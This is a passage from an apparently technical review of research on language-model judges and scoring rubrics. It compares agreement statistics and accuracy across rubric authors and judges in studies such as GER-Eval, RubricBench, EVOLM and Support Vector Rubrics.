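The paper's summary of the USR results is too favourable to GPT-4o's rubric. The text gives an ICC of about 0.7 to 0.8 for both rubrics, but only two of GPT-4o's seven criteria, "Depth" and "Coherence", reach 0.7. The average ICC is 0.60 for GPT-4o's rubric and 0.77 for Llama's.

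These tables also don't specify the type of ICC. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms and ask researchers to state which one they used. The form could make a large difference here, because if 0.79 were the reliability of the five judges' average, a single judge's reliability would be only 0.43. The researchers also report Krippendorff's alpha, which describes single scores and counts differences in strictness as disagreement. On USR, alpha is never more than about 0.01 below the ICC, so it is safe to read the ICCs as agreement between single judges.

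Siro and colleagues also report higher rank correlations on USR (about 0.7 to 0.9) than on SumPubMed (below 0.3). Differences in how strict the judges are don't affect a rank correlation, so the low values on SumPubMed mean that the judges ranked the summaries differently.

The plots of these correlations leave out the model that wrote the rubric, presumably because they compare the other models' scores with that model's. If so, they allow a small test of whether a rubric transfers better within a family. With GPT-4o's rubric on USR, the average correlation with GPT-4o's scores was 0.59 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.63 for Llama and 0.62 for Qwen. (All three averages are below the range given in the paper's text.) GPT-4o-mini's scores were therefore no closer to GPT-4o's than Llama's or Qwen's were. But GPT-4o-mini is also less capable than GPT-4o, which could hide a family effect.

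With 50 texts, all these figures are imprecise. A correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.88, and one of 0.2 has an interval of roughly −0.08 to 0.45. The difference between the datasets is far too large to be noise, but the order of the criteria within SumPubMed and a difference of 0.04 between two judges' correlations both mean very little. Each model also wrote only one rubric per dataset, so the comparison between GPT-4o and Llama only compares those particular rubrics.

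### Which rubric transferred better?

Which rubric does better depends on the statistic. "Coherence", "Engagement" and "Relevance" appear in both USR rubrics. For all three, the ICC is higher with Llama's version and kappa is higher with GPT-4o's. Across all criteria, kappa averages 0.46 for GPT-4o's rubric and 0.37 for Llama's, while the ICC is higher for Llama's.

A likely reason is the number of different scores the judges used. Kappa counts near misses as disagreements, and near misses are more common on longer scales. The human-written criteria in *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) show how strong this effect can be, because their scales differ in length. Annotators scored some qualities as 0 or 1, some from 1 to 3, and overall quality from 1 to 5. When the five models applied these criteria without examples, they agreed as follows:

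| Human-written criterion (USR) | Points on the scale | ICC | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses knowledge | 2 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Understandable | 2 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Interesting | 3 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Maintains context | 3 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Natural | 3 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Overall quality | 5 | 0.72 | 0.24 |

On the two-point scales, the ICC and kappa are almost the same. Kappa is about 0.15 lower than the ICC on the three-point scales and almost 0.5 lower on the five-point scale, although the ICC for overall quality is among the highest in the table.

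The gap between ICC and kappa averages 0.40 with Llama's rubric and 0.14 with GPT-4o's. One would expect such gaps if the judges spread their scores over about five values with Llama's rubric but only two or three with GPT-4o's. For "Creativity" the gap is just 0.01, as if nearly every reply had received one of two scores. GPT-4o's higher kappas are therefore weak evidence that its criteria were clearer.

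The ICC is the more relevant figure for using the scores to compare texts, and by that measure Llama's rubric transferred better on USR. This counts against the abstract's claim that closed models such as GPT-4o achieve better "cross-model generalization" than open ones such as Llama. On SumPubMed, GPT-4o's rubric has the higher average ICC, but only slightly (0.09 versus 0.07).

Part of the difference on USR comes from the criteria each model chose. Llama's rubric covers only general qualities of a reply. GPT-4o's also includes "Humor", "Creativity" and "Politeness", which have three of its four lowest ICCs. Most replies in an everyday conversation are probably neither funny nor rude, so the judges have few differences to agree on. But on the three criteria that both rubrics contain, Llama's average ICC is higher, at 0.77 compared with 0.64.

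### The same judges with human-written rubrics

A control that Siro and colleagues report in an appendix suggests that the low agreement on SumPubMed is not a failure of transfer. They also had the models apply each dataset's human-written rubric, and calculated the agreement between the models. The ranges below are across criteria, with averages in brackets.

| Dataset | ICC without examples | ICC with examples |
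|---|---|---|
| USR | 0.55 to 0.75 (0.66) | 0.58 to 0.76 (0.67) |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.31 to 0.69 (0.55) | 0.21 to 0.65 (0.47) |
| SummEval | 0.33 to 0.62 (0.48) | 0.31 to 0.54 (0.42) |
| SumPubMed | 0.10 to 0.31 (0.17) | −0.01 to 0.16 (0.08) |

The judges also hardly agreed on SumPubMed when people wrote the rubric, so model authorship can't be the main cause of the low agreement. On USR, average agreement was 0.66 with the human rubric, between 0.60 with GPT-4o's and 0.77 with Llama's. The dataset predicts how well the judges will agree far better than the rubric's author does.

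Model authorship may make rubrics slightly worse on SumPubMed, where the model-written ones average 0.07 and 0.09. But the human rubric scored 0.08 once the judges also saw examples, and 50 texts are too few to distinguish between such small values.

When the researchers added a few scored examples, the ICC fell on 15 of the 19 human-written criteria, including every criterion for HelpSteer2 and SummEval. This is surprising because the examples might be expected to give the judges a common standard, as sample essays do for human markers.

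The control also casts doubt on the good result for USR. One human-written item is a rating of the overall impression the reply makes. The judges' ICC on it was 0.72 without examples and 0.76 with them, as high as on most of the specific criteria that either model wrote. The five judges evidently share a general sense of which replies are better, and they may fall back on it whatever the criterion is. GER-Eval did not test the judges without a rubric, but this item comes close to that condition, and the result suggests that the model-written criteria added little to the agreement.

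These results give little support to the "evaluation dialect" as a claim about rubrics. If models had trouble specifically with each other's criteria, they should agree noticeably less when applying them than when applying criteria written by people. Agreement was slightly lower with GPT-4o's rubric on USR, but higher with Llama's. The weaker claim that each judge applies criteria in its own way, whoever wrote them, remains plausible. Testing it requires more judges and more kinds of text than GER-Eval includes.

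### Do models understand their own rubrics best?

Siro and colleagues also claim that models interpret their own rubrics most effectively, human rubrics moderately well and other models' rubrics least consistently. If true, this would mean that a judge does worse with any rubric it did not write, but the three parts of the claim refer to different quantities.

For a model's own rubric, the researchers measured stability by comparing the scores the same judge gave with and without examples. For human rubrics, they mainly looked at how closely the judge's scores correlated with human scores. For other models' rubrics, they measured agreement between different judges. One would expect a judge to agree with itself more than with other judges, even if it understood every rubric equally well.

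With its own rubric on SumPubMed, GPT-4o gave the same score with and without examples 92% of the time, but the correlation between its two sets of scores was only 0.53. A judge that gives almost every summary the same score can reach 92% exact agreement without distinguishing well between them. The 92% is therefore less impressive than it looks next to the ICC between models, which was below 0.2.

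The right comparison is between a judge's stability with its own rubric and its stability with a human-written one, and the paper includes the numbers for it.

| Average over five judges and four datasets | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Same score with and without examples | 69% | 71% |
| Correlation between the two sets of scores | 0.71 | 0.76 |

By this measure, models are no more consistent with their own rubrics than with human ones. The text describes correlations above 0.8 as typical for a model's own rubric, but only eight of the 20 combinations of judge and dataset exceed that value.

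The small lead for human rubrics is no more trustworthy. It comes from USR, where the human criteria include two pass/fail items, on which exact matches are easy. The different lengths of the human criteria's scales also seem to inflate the correlations. Every judge gives lower numbers on an item scored 0 or 1 than on one scored from 1 to 5, so pooling all the scores produces a correlation even when judges disagree about the texts. Without USR, the models' own rubrics are ahead by about one percentage point in exact agreement and 0.02 in correlation, so the two kinds of rubric are practically equal.

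The same inflation affects the comparison with human scores. Siro and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between GPT-4o and the human annotators on USR when GPT-4o applies the human rubric without examples. Their correlations for the individual criteria average only 0.51, ranging from 0.32 for naturalness to 0.72 for overall quality. That is still respectable, given that Mehri and Eskenazi found average correlations of 0.49 to 0.72 between pairs of human annotators on the half of the dataset that uses conversations from the Topical-Chat collection.

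The researchers compared the judges with people only for human-written criteria, so none of these correlations involve a borrowed rubric. The transfer test therefore measures consistency, but it doesn't show whether Llama's rubric brings GPT-4o's scores any closer to human ones.

A proper test of the claim would compare the model that wrote a rubric with other models applying the same rubric. If GPT-4o applied its own criteria differently from other models, two other judges' scores should match each other more closely than either matches GPT-4o's, and this pattern should disappear when all three apply a rubric that none of them wrote. The researchers probably collected enough scores to check this, but the published ICCs combine all pairs of judges into one number.

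### Why agreement collapsed on SumPubMed

Siro and colleagues attribute the result to missing knowledge. Judges that differ in what they know about biology will disagree about whether a summary is accurate, but they can all recognise fluent English. This is plausible in general. For example, one summary in the dataset is about the evolution of a family of enzymes in worms that live on plants, and most people would find it difficult to judge whether it covers the main findings.

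But the pattern across criteria doesn't fit that explanation. If a lack of knowledge were the problem, the judges should still agree about "Clarity", "Conciseness" and "Coherence", which require less of it. On SumPubMed, the ICCs for these are between −0.02 and 0.05. "Accuracy" and "Completeness", for which knowledge should matter most, had slightly higher ICCs, from 0.07 to 0.19. A judge could assess the human rubric's item on repetition without knowing any biology, but its ICC was 0.12 without examples and 0.16 with them.

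The other datasets show the same pattern. On SummEval, with the human rubric and no examples, the judges agreed most on "Consistency" (0.62), meaning whether the summary is faithful to the article, and least on "Fluency" (0.33). On HelpSteer2, the ICC was 0.45 for "Correctness" and 0.31 for "Coherence". On USR, the ICC was highest for whether the reply uses the fact supplied with the conversation. The 2024 judges therefore often agreed more on content than on style. However, the relevant facts in USR and SummEval are in the source text, so these criteria test reading more than background knowledge.

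Vague criteria are another possible cause. A criterion like "Depth" gives a judge little guidance, and a specialist text may allow more interpretations of it. Yet with Llama's rubrics, criteria with the same names worked well on USR but not on SumPubMed: the ICC was 0.79 on USR and 0.05 on SumPubMed for "Coherence", and 0.73 and 0.03 for "Relevance". The wording may have differed between the two rubrics, but probably not enough to explain such a drop.

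There is one hint that more precise wording helps. The human item on informativeness gives raters a procedure, which is to look for the same key terms in the summaries, such as "Nematodes", and compare how often they occur. Without examples, this item had the highest ICC of any criterion on SumPubMed, at 0.31. But its ICC fell to 0.13 when the judges saw examples, so the high value may be due to chance.

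The most convincing explanation is that the summaries were too similar in quality. An ICC depends on how much the texts differ, and the two datasets vary greatly in this respect. For *SUMPUBMED* (Gupta, Bharti and colleagues, 2021), graduate students rated 50 summaries from 1 to 10. These are presumably the 50 that GER-Eval used, since the dataset has no other human ratings. The standard deviations of the ratings were between 0.71 and 0.88, or 8% to 10% of the width of the scale.

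USR, by contrast, deliberately mixes good and bad replies. For each Topical-Chat conversation, Mehri and Eskenazi collected two replies by people and four from a small model they had trained. The human replies averaged 4.80 and 4.25 for overall quality on a scale from 1 to 5, while the machine replies averaged between 2.29 and 2.76. The standard deviation of these six averages alone is 1.0, a quarter of the scale's width. In the other half of the dataset, which uses PersonaChat conversations, it is 0.7. A judge that could only tell human replies from machine replies would get much of the order right.

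A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The judges' ICC for overall quality on USR was 0.72 with the human rubric and no examples. If true quality has a standard deviation of 25% of the scale, that ICC implies errors with a standard deviation of about 16% of the scale. Suppose the judges make errors of the same size on SumPubMed, where quality varies by only 8% to 10%. The ICC would then be

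0.08² / (0.08² + 0.16²) = 0.20

at the lower end and about 0.28 at the upper end. With the human rubric, the ICCs on SumPubMed actually averaged 0.17 without examples. The similarity of the texts could therefore account for most of the drop, even if the judges applied their criteria just as well to biomedicine as to conversation.

This estimate takes the spread of quality from human ratings, which may be poor. The raters on SumPubMed were students of language processing, not biology, and Gupta and colleagues note that technical terms made it hard for them to judge informativeness. Preprocessing had also replaced every number in the articles and summaries with a placeholder, so neither a person nor a model could check a dose or a gene count. If the raters missed real differences between the summaries, the true spread is larger than the spread in their scores, and similar quality among the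 summaries explains less of the judges' disagreement.

The human ratings may be noisy. With the human rubric and no examples, the five judges' correlations with the human scores on individual criteria ranged from −0.26 to 0.19 and averaged about −0.04. Gupta and colleagues had earlier compared the same kind of ratings with ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words a summary shares with a reference summary, and found correlations between −0.25 and 0.20. They took this as evidence against ROUGE, but because the five language models also failed to match the ratings, the ratings may be part of the problem. The low correlations on SumPubMed are therefore not good evidence that the judges were wrong.

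One result suggests that the judges nevertheless had different preferences. When the judges used their own rubrics on SumPubMed, each judge's scores with examples correlated with its scores without them at 0.56 on average, and at 0.71 for Mixtral. Judges that scored the summaries at random would not be this consistent. Some of the consistency may come from the criteria, since a judge that always scores "Engagement" low and "Clarity" high would look consistent even if it didn't distinguish between the summaries. The rest would have to come from judges responding consistently to features of the text that the other judges ignore or value differently.

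Planting errors in the summaries would help separate these explanations. A researcher could swap two gene names in some summaries, repeat sentences in others, and leave the rest alone. If the judges agreed about the repetition but not about the gene names, missing knowledge would be the likely cause. If they agreed about both, the original summaries were too alike to show whether the rubrics transfer.

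## Experiments that swap the rubric's author or its judge and measure accuracy

The transfer test by Siro and colleagues left open whether a rubric written by another model makes a judge more accurate. Several papers from 2026 come closer to answering this, usually in a side experiment meant to show that a new way of writing rubrics works with more than one model. Most of them measure preference accuracy on benchmarks of paired answers. Hardly any test every combination of rubric author and judge, so it often remains unknown how much more accurate a judge is with its own rubric than with another model's.

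### One judge, several authors

In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, the judge compares two generated images, and the author model writes the rubric from as few as 100 preference pairs. For each pair, the author writes criteria explaining why one image is better. A further call checks whether these criteria lead to the right preference, and criteria that don't are sent back for revision. The criteria that pass then go into a single rubric for the whole task.

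As reported above, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged most accurately with its own rubric, followed by GPT-5's and then Qwen3-VL-8B's. The paper also gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B when it judges with its own rubric, which leaves only one cell of the crossed table empty:

| | Judge: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Judge: Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric by Gemini | 79.2% | ? |
| Rubric by Qwen | 77.5% | 70.2% |

If Qwen scored 71.9% with Gemini's rubric, both judges would do 1.7 points better with that rubric than with Qwen's. Gemini would be the better author, and the own-rubric advantage would be zero. If Qwen scored 68.5%, each judge would do 1.7 points better with its own rubric, so that advantage would be 1.7 points. Nothing in the paper makes one value more likely than the other.

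The 0.9-point gap between GPT-5's rubric and Gemini's own is also uncertain, because each author contributed just one rubric, although the sampling error with 14,400 test pairs is only about 0.3 points. Gemini gained 3.3 points from its own rubric in this experiment but 1.7 in the paper's main evaluation, where its own rubric brought it to 78.3%, the same accuracy it reached here with GPT-5's.

The information given to the rubric's author makes a much larger difference. When the author also received examples of human preferences with reasons, Gemini's accuracy with its own rubric rose from 78.3% to 90.8%, and Qwen's rose from 70.2% to 85.0%. Qwen, the smaller model, was more accurate with a rubric based on these examples than Gemini was with a rubric written without them. Some of this gain may not carry over to other images, since the examples came from the training portion of the same benchmark.

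*Rubrics on Trial* compares rubric authors on text. Its method builds a rubric one criterion at a time. To test a proposed criterion, a model writes an answer that meets it, then edits the answer to violate it. The model also writes the best answer it can that violates the criterion, then edits that answer to meet it. The method keeps the criterion only if the answer that meets it is better in both pairs. The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy as the judge, first with rubrics each author wrote in one go and then with rubrics the same author developed using this method.

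| Author | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 78.7 → 86.2 | 79.2 → 83.4 | 72.2 → 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.2 → 81.5 | 73.1 → 78.8 | 74.0 → 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.3 → 78.8 | 77.7 → 84.8 | 73.3 → 77.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 65.1 → 76.0 | 74.9 → 82.0 | 69.1 → 73.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9 → 64.0 | 72.1 → 77.6 | 70.7 → 73.6 |

GPT-4.1 is from the same model family as the judge, but it is the weakest rubric author on JudgeBench and RM-Bench and the second weakest on Chat-Hard. Any benefit from a shared family is too small to make up for its weaker rubrics.

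The choice of rubric author affects accuracy most on JudgeBench, by 22 points with the developed rubrics, and least on Chat-Hard, by under 4. This is likely because JudgeBench consists of difficult questions with a right answer, which the author can put into the rubric. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which of four numbers is prime, and the criterion is "Selects (C) 29." The judge only has to look for the letter, so the rubric works for any judge that can read it, whatever that judge considers a good answer. The ranking of rubric authors on JudgeBench may therefore largely reflect how many of the questions each can solve.

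In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores a code repository with search and command-line tools, then writes a rubric for fixing a particular bug. OpenAI's GPT-5 applies the rubric to proposed fixes without running any code. Its input includes the bug report, the rubric and the fix, but not the repository.

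For each of 500 bugs, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B proposed 16 fixes and the verifier had to pick one. Random picks solved 39.6% of the bugs, and perfect picks would have solved 65.6%. GPT-5 reached 50.2% when it rated the fixes without a rubric and 54.2% when it used Claude's rubric. When the weaker Qwen3-32B proposed the fixes, the rubric raised the result from 37.1% to 40.6%.

Claude's knowledge of the repository can't be the only reason for these gains. In another condition, Claude explored the repository and wrote a fix, and GPT-5 rated how similar each of the 16 candidates was to that fix. This solved 49.6%, slightly less than GPT-5 alone. Claude evidently conveyed its knowledge better through a list of requirements than through a fix, probably because a correct fix can look quite different from Claude's.

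Raghavendra and colleagues also varied which model wrote the rubrics while keeping GPT-5 as the judge. The best rubrics came from Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are all strong at programming and unrelated to GPT-5. Rubrics written by strong models can still be too strict. Among fixes that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 classed 46% of the rubric's objections as of little use, for instance because a criterion required one particular way of fixing the bug.

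### One set of rubrics, several judges

*Rubrics on Trial* also includes the opposite experiment, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rubrics stay fixed and the judge changes. The developed rubrics beat the ones written in one go for all five judges on all three benchmarks. The results for four of the judges on JudgeBench are:

| Judge | Rubric written in one go | Developed rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.3% | 78.8% |
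| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 72.0% | 79.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 80.8% |

The better rubrics helped the weaker judges most, and the range in accuracy across judges shrank from 10.4 points to 2.0, as expected if precise criteria leave a judge less to decide. Changing the rubric's author had moved accuracy by 22 points on the same benchmark. Judges with similar accuracy may still disagree on individual pairs, since two judges can both be right 80% of the time and make different mistakes.

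The two experiments together still don't show whether judges are more accurate with rubrics from their own model family. Qwen and GPT models both wrote rubrics and served as judges, but Qwen3-Max judged only with DeepSeek's rubrics. Two more runs, with Qwen3-Max applying GPT-4.1's rubrics and Qwen3.5's rubrics, would complete the set of author and judge pairings for those two families.

### A bank of criteria with learned weights

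In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) build one large bank of criteria from human preferences and select a few for each prompt, rather than writing a new rubric each time. They start with about 36,600 preference pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset of chat answers. For each pair, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, proposes two to six criteria that the preferred answer meets better than the rejected one. A program then merges near-duplicates.

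GPT-OSS-120B also applies the criteria. Given two answers, a and b, it decides for each criterion whether each answer passes and which is better. The result is a number zᵢ, which is 1 if only a passes, −1 if only b passes and 0 otherwise, plus 0.25 if a is better on that criterion or minus 0.25 if b is. The overall verdict on a prompt x depends on

F = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ

where a positive F means that a wins. The factor αᵢ(x) is the relevance of criterion i to the prompt, which a small neural network estimates from the prompt's words, and wᵢ is the criterion's general importance. Training adjusts both so that F favours the answers people preferred.

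The method is named after support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends on the hardest examples. After each round of training, Sun and colleagues collect the pairs in which the preferred answer loses or only narrowly wins. For these pairs, GPT-OSS-120B writes new answers that are plausible but worse, then derives more criteria from the differences. After three rounds, the bank held 1,024 criteria, and F uses six of them for each prompt.

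To test transfer, the researchers froze the bank, the network and the weights, and had other models supply the zᵢ for the 1,147 pairs in *RubricBench*.

| Judge | Criteria from the bank | Rubric by the judge itself | No rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.8% | 59.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 82.4% | 57.6% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.3% | 51.8% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.2% | 64.4% | 56.5% |
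| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.4% | 53.9% | 55.3% |
| Average | 80.6% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The four judges that had no part in building the bank averaged 80.1% accuracy, less than three points below the original judge. Being from the same model family as the rubric's author did not visibly improve accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B, the judge most closely related to the author, had the lowest accuracy, while Qwen came within half a point of the original judge. However, GPT-OSS-20B is a small model, which could hide a family effect.

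These judges received a learned selection of criteria and a learned weight for each. In an ordinary change of judge, the new model gets only the criteria and has to weight them itself. When Sun and colleagues gave the six selected criteria equal weights, accuracy with the original judge fell from 82.8% to 64.3%.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose three criteria have combined weights (α times w) of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. Answer a is better on the first criterion and is the only one to pass it, while answer b is better on the other two and is the only one to pass them. F is then 0.6 × 1.25 − 0.1 × 1.25 − 0.1 × 1.25, or 0.5, and a wins. If every combined weight is 1 instead, F is −1.25 and b wins.

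Without their weights, the criteria gave 64.3% accuracy, 9 points above what GPT-OSS-120B achieved without a rubric. But 18.5 of the 27.6 points gained depend on the weighting. The top-ranked criterion alone gave 81.5%. A single criterion's weight can't change which answer wins, so most of the benefit seems to come from knowing which criterion to trust for a given prompt. If all six count equally, the other five can outweigh the top-ranked one. Anyone who reuses the bank therefore needs the ranking at least as much as the wording. The experiment doesn't show how well a new judge would do if it received the six criteria as a plain list and weighed them itself.

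The large gain may also be specific to *RubricBench*. On RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.2% with the bank and 87.0% without a rubric, and the researchers didn't try other judges on those benchmarks. *RubricBench* also draws some of its pairs from HelpSteer3, the dataset behind the bank. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with the test pairs, but the remaining examples may still reflect the same annotators' preferences.

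Two rubrics can also give a judge nearly equal accuracy but different verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B scored 83.1% with human-written rubrics, almost the same as with the bank, but it chose different answers for 26.8% of the pairs. It got 42 pairs wrong under both, compared with about 33 expected if the two sets of errors were independent. In one case, a user wanted a self-introduction polished. The bank's criteria on structure and coherence favoured an answer that only listed suggestions, while the human rubric required the revised text.

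### Rubrics trained for one judge

Instead of building a bank, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, train the author. Qwen3-8B writes a rubric for a question, and a much smaller judge, Qwen3-1.7B, uses it to score two answers from 0 to 1. The author's reward is

0.7 × (score of the better answer − score of the worse answer) + 0.3 × f

where f is 1 if the rubric has the required format and 0 otherwise. No person labels the answers. Qwen3-8B is also learning to answer questions at the same time, and in the simplest case the "better" answer is a recent one and the "worse" answer comes from an earlier stage of its training. The judge doesn't change. Such an author could learn to write good criteria in general, or criteria that happen to suit Qwen3-1.7B.

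Li and colleagues gave the trained author's rubrics to three other judges: Qwen3-8B, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-3-7B, and Mistral-7B. Each cell below shows a judge's accuracy with rubrics that Qwen3-8B wrote before and after the training.

| | Qwen3-1.7B (training judge) | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RewardBench 2** | 26.2 → 46.0 | 39.7 → 62.4 | 40.5 → 43.9 | 30.1 → 28.7 |
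| Factuality | 27.8 → 37.2 | 37.4 → 49.9 | 36.2 → 37.9 | 27.8 → 29.4 |
| Precise instructions | 26.5 → 30.6 | 33.6 → 41.7 | 24.7 → 26.4 | 22.9 → 25.4 |
| Mathematics | 38.1 → 54.0 | 51.5 → 74.3 | 57.7 → 54.0 | 28.6 → 28.5 |
| Safety | 25.0 → 43.5 | 49.9 → 55.3 | 48.7 → 48.0 | 38.5 → 31.9 |
| Focus | 30.2 → 54.4 | 45.5 → 71.0 | 43.2 → 39.9 | 28.5 → 35.0 |
| Ties | 9.7 → 56.1 | 20.3 → 82.2 | 32.5 → 57.6 | 34.2 → 22.1 |
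| **JudgeBench** | 36.0 → 43.4 | 46.6 → 62.3 | 38.0 → 39.1 | 24.6 → 35.7 |
| Knowledge | 34.4 → 45.5 | 48.1 → 57.1 | 40.9 → 42.9 | 31.2 → 36.4 |
| Reasoning | 38.8 → 39.8 | 33.7 → 68.4 | 32.7 → 31.6 | 17.3 → 34.7 |
| Mathematics | 30.4 → 30.4 | 53.6 → 66.1 | 37.5 → 26.8 | 28.6 → 33.9 |
| Coding | 42.9 → 61.9 | 61.9 → 61.9 | 40.5 → 59.5 | 11.9 → 38.1 |

Both Qwen judges gained about 20 points on RewardBench 2, while OLMo gained 3.4 and Mistral lost 1.4. The averages for OLMo and Mistral depend heavily on "Ties", a category of questions with several correct answers. In the other five categories, the training raised the Qwen judges' scores by 14.4 and 14.9 points but barely changed those of the two judges from other families (OLMo lost 0.9 and Mistral gained 0.8).

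On JudgeBench, Mistral gained 11.1 points but reached only 35.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Presumably it often gave both answers the same score, which counted as a miss. If so, a rubric can raise accuracy just by making ties less common. The paper concludes that one can train a rubric author with one judge and use it with others without retraining. That is clearly true of Qwen3-8B, but the evidence for other families is weak.

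With the trained rubrics, OLMo became less accurate in mathematics on both benchmarks, while Qwen3-8B gained 22.8 and 12.5 points. This is puzzling because the trained rubrics seem specific enough to help any judge. The share of criteria that contain a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. For a problem about the largest area with a perimeter of 48, for example, the criterion with most of the weight gives the answer, 144. The rubric-writing model may partly have learned how Qwen judges turn a list of criteria into a score. Differences in the judges' ability could also explain the results, at least for Mistral-7B, an older model.

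The training can work when the author and judge come from different families. When Li and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B as the author in the same way, its rubrics reached 45.3% on RewardBench 2, almost the same as the Qwen author's 46.0%. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 34.0%. Together with the small gains for OLMo as a judge, this suggests that training an author with a particular judge matters more than sharing its family. No judge outside the Qwen family used a rubric by its own family, so these results also don't show whether judges do better with such rubrics.

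Without training, GPT-4.1 wrote better rubrics for the small Qwen judge than Qwen3-8B did on RewardBench 2, where the judge's accuracy was 36.6% with GPT-4.1's rubrics and 26.2% with Qwen3-8B's. The order reversed on research questions, where accuracy was measured against the ranking that expert-written rubrics produced. The judge reached 57.2% with Qwen3-8B's rubrics and 51.0% with GPT-4.1's.

One way to reduce overfitting to a single judge is to train the rubric author with several. Li and colleagues used five small judges from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. In one version, the reward was the share of judges that scored the better answer higher, minus a penalty for disagreement of 1 − κ, where κ is Fleiss' kappa for their votes. With this version's rubrics, OLMo-3-7B's accuracy on JudgeBench was 47.4%, up from about 39% with rubrics trained for one judge. The researchers describe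 all the multi-judge versions as consistently better. But with two others, which rewarded the average gap between scores, OLMo's accuracy on RewardBench 2 was only 38.3% and 39.5%, lower than the 40.5% it reached with untrained rubrics. The first version is promising, although one of its five training judges was a small OLMo model.

A rubric that transfers well on a preference benchmark may still be a poor choice for reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1's rubrics scored ten points higher than untrained Qwen3-8B's on RewardBench 2, but the models that Li and colleagues trained with GPT-4.1's rubrics averaged 66.7% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for the untrained Qwen3-8B's rubrics and 69.3% for the trained author's. A reward model that works without rubrics scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, but the model trained with it did worst, at 59.7%.

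### Human-written and self-written rubrics

The largest differences appear when people replace the model as author. The table gives the accuracy of seven judges in *RubricBench*.

| Judge | No rubric | Self-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
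| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Every judge was 22 to 28 points more accurate with criteria written by people than with its own. This is the opposite of what we would expect if judges applied their own criteria much better than other people's. The number of criteria doesn't explain the gap. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with just two randomly chosen human criteria, while sampling more self-written rubrics left it at around 57%.

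One test prompt reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human-written rubric requires the answer to say that the interest rate is missing and ask for it, while the model-written rubric checks the arithmetic. With the model-written rubric, the judge preferred an answer that assumed a 3% rate to one that asked for the rate. The judge could presumably have noticed the missing rate if the rubric had included a criterion for it.

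People wrote these rubrics without seeing the answers, so the rubrics didn't just describe the winner. But the benchmark uses pairs chosen to mislead models, for example because the worse answer is longer or better formatted. This is probably why two of the judges did worse than guessing when they had no rubric. The gap between human-written and self-written rubrics may be smaller on ordinary pairs.

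Small differences on this benchmark are also unreliable. GPT-4o-mini scored 40.2% without a rubric here and 56.1% in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, who used the same pairs and a very similar prompt. Using its own rubrics raised its accuracy by 6.5 points here but lowered it by 4.3 points in theirs. GPT-OSS-120B's scores with human-written rubrics were closer, at 84.7% and 83.1% in the two papers, so the large effect of human authorship seems stable.

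Among these studies, only *RubricBench* reports results for every combination of rubric author and judge, in an appendix that treats people as one "family" and Gemini as the other. Two human annotators and Gemini judged 100 of the pairs with both human-written and Gemini-written rubrics.

| | Human judges | Judge: Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written rubric | 92% | 83% |
| Rubric by Gemini | 61% | 54% |

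With human-written rubrics, human judges were 92% accurate and Gemini was 83% accurate. With Gemini's rubrics, people did almost as badly as Gemini, at 61% and 54%. On average, accuracy was 30 points higher with human-written rubrics than with Gemini's, and 8 points higher with human judges than with Gemini. Judges were only 1 point more accurate on average when the rubric came from their own side, human or Gemini, than when it came from the other.

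With 100 pairs per cell, the standard error of the own-rubric advantage is about 4 points if the errors in the cells are independent. The table therefore rules out an advantage anywhere near as large as the effect of authorship, but not one of several points. An advantage of that size would hardly matter when choosing between an expert's rubric and a model's, but it could easily decide the choice between two similarly capable models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini in the image experiment, whose rubrics were only 0.9 points apart.

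## Panels of judges from several families applying one rubric

Two judges can be equally accurate with a rubric and still disagree about many individual texts. When Siro and colleagues compared scores given by judge models from 2024, the judges hardly agreed on biomedical summaries, regardless of who wrote the criteria. Recent judges from different families agree much more. They mostly agree on which criteria a response meets, and almost completely on which of the tested models are better, but they often disagree about how high the scores should be.

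### Criteria written by experts

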